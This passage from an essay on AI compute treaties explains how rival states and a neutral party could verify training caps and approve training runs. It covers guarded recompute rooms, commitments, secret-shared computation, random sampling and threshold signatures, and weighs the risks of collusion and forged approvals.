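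The size of the secret determines which method is safer. A model with 387 billion weights at two bytes each fills 774 gigabytes. If B's machine leaked 1,000 bits per second out of the room, stealing the model would take almost 200 years, but stealing a 64-bit compute total would take less than a tenth of a second. If the secret is split instead, B and N can recover all of it at once by pooling their shares, whatever its size. But a compute total takes so little work that MPC can handle it in seconds.

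So large secrets should stay in the room, and small ones can be split into shares. This is only a rule of thumb, because some small secrets are contained in large ones. For example, B might want to know whether A trained its model on a particular stolen document, which takes a single bit to answer. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the room could matter.

After a check, guards can wipe or destroy the machines in the room, whereas A can't make sure that B deletes its shares.

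### A combined design

Suppose A and B have a combined monthly cap, and the treaty also requires random checks of what their chips did. The two states and N could divide the work like this:

1. During the month, each state publishes a hash of every work record and a Pedersen commitment to the chip-hours in it. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the state's total.
2. After the month ends, A, B and N draw 3,000 records from each state, using a joint random number that nobody could have predicted when the states made their commitments.
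3. In a guarded room in each state, three machines recompute the chosen work from plaintext and check the chip-hours. They release only a commitment to the number of records that failed, with a mask that the host state chose in advance.
4. Each state splits its total and its number of failures into shares, and the parties check these against the commitments. They compute on the shares whether the combined total is within the cap and whether each state had at most two failures. They publish one bit.
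5. A, B and N sign the verdict with a threshold signature, so C can check it against one public key.

Without the commitments in the first step, A could show honest records in the room and enter a different total in the joint computation. Because the final rule runs on shares, a state with one hardware fault doesn't have to admit it to its rival. The tolerance weakens the check, however. With 3,000 samples, 0.21% of a state's records must be false for the check to have a 95% chance of catching it, compared with 0.1% without the tolerance.

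Recomputing is quick in plaintext. If each of the 3,000 records covers 2,048 tokens from the 387-billion-weight model, one pass over all of them takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Ten chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 20 minutes. The same work on secret shares would take at least 19 hours. The plaintext run would take longer if the machines had to imitate another chip's rounding in software.

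The next table shows what N could do by secretly helping one of the states.

| Part | If N helps A | If N helps B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | A still can't predict it if B adds a secret string that it fixed in advance | B may be able to steer the sample towards records that interest it |
| Guarded room | A can't get a false result past B's machine | B can't get A's data past A's machine, except through a hidden channel |
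| Joint computation | A can read B's total and, in a protocol that needs an honest majority, change the verdict | B can do the same to A |
| Signature by two of three | A and N can sign a false verdict, and B can only protest | B and N can sign a false verdict, and A can only protest |

If N helps B, B learns a few of A's numbers, whereas it would have learned A's model if the parties had recomputed everything on shares. The treaty could reduce the remaining risk by using more neutrals, or by requiring all three parties to sign, which would give each a veto. Choosing different neutrals for the room and the joint computation would also help, so that one corrupt official can't interfere with both.

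The room remains the hardest part to build and guard. If proofs become practical for frontier models, they could replace the room without changing the random sample or the joint computation. A would publish a proof for each selected record, referring to the same hash and commitment. Sable includes a circuit that proves one step of the hash function BLAKE3, covering 64 bytes, in 2.8 microseconds. Tying a proof to the hash of a user's request would therefore take a small fraction of a second. Tying it to a hash of all 774 gigabytes of weights would take about ten hours, but A would have to do that only once per model.

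### Several signatures before a training run

States could also split a key to control training in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews several proposals in which a large training run can start only after all or most of a group of governments approve it cryptographically. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

A threshold signature would suit this purpose, because each chip would check only one signature, however many governments held shares of the key. When a new state joined, the members could split the same key again without changing the chips. But former members might keep their old shares, and enough of them acting together could still approve a run.

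Harack and colleagues point out that if every holder has to sign, every holder has a veto. If approval required all five shares, each kept in a different place, destroying one would end all future approvals. If any three of the five were enough, training could continue after the loss of two, but three governments could also approve a run that the other two considered forbidden. If the treaty with two members in each bloc and three neutrals required four signatures, either bloc would need two neutrals on its side to start a run that the other opposed or to stop one that the other wanted.

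The chips would also have to refuse to work without approval. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip, together taking up less than 1% of its area. The circuits check an elliptic-curve signature against a public key that the maker has permanently fixed in the hardware. If the December 2026 weaknesses extend to elliptic curves, an attacker who knew the method could forge approvals, and no software update could replace the key.

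Ansari knows of no prototype, and one open question is what the chips should do when a government doesn't respond. If they treat silence as consent, an attacker can start a forbidden run by knocking enough signers offline, but if they treat it as refusal, the same attack stops everyone's training.
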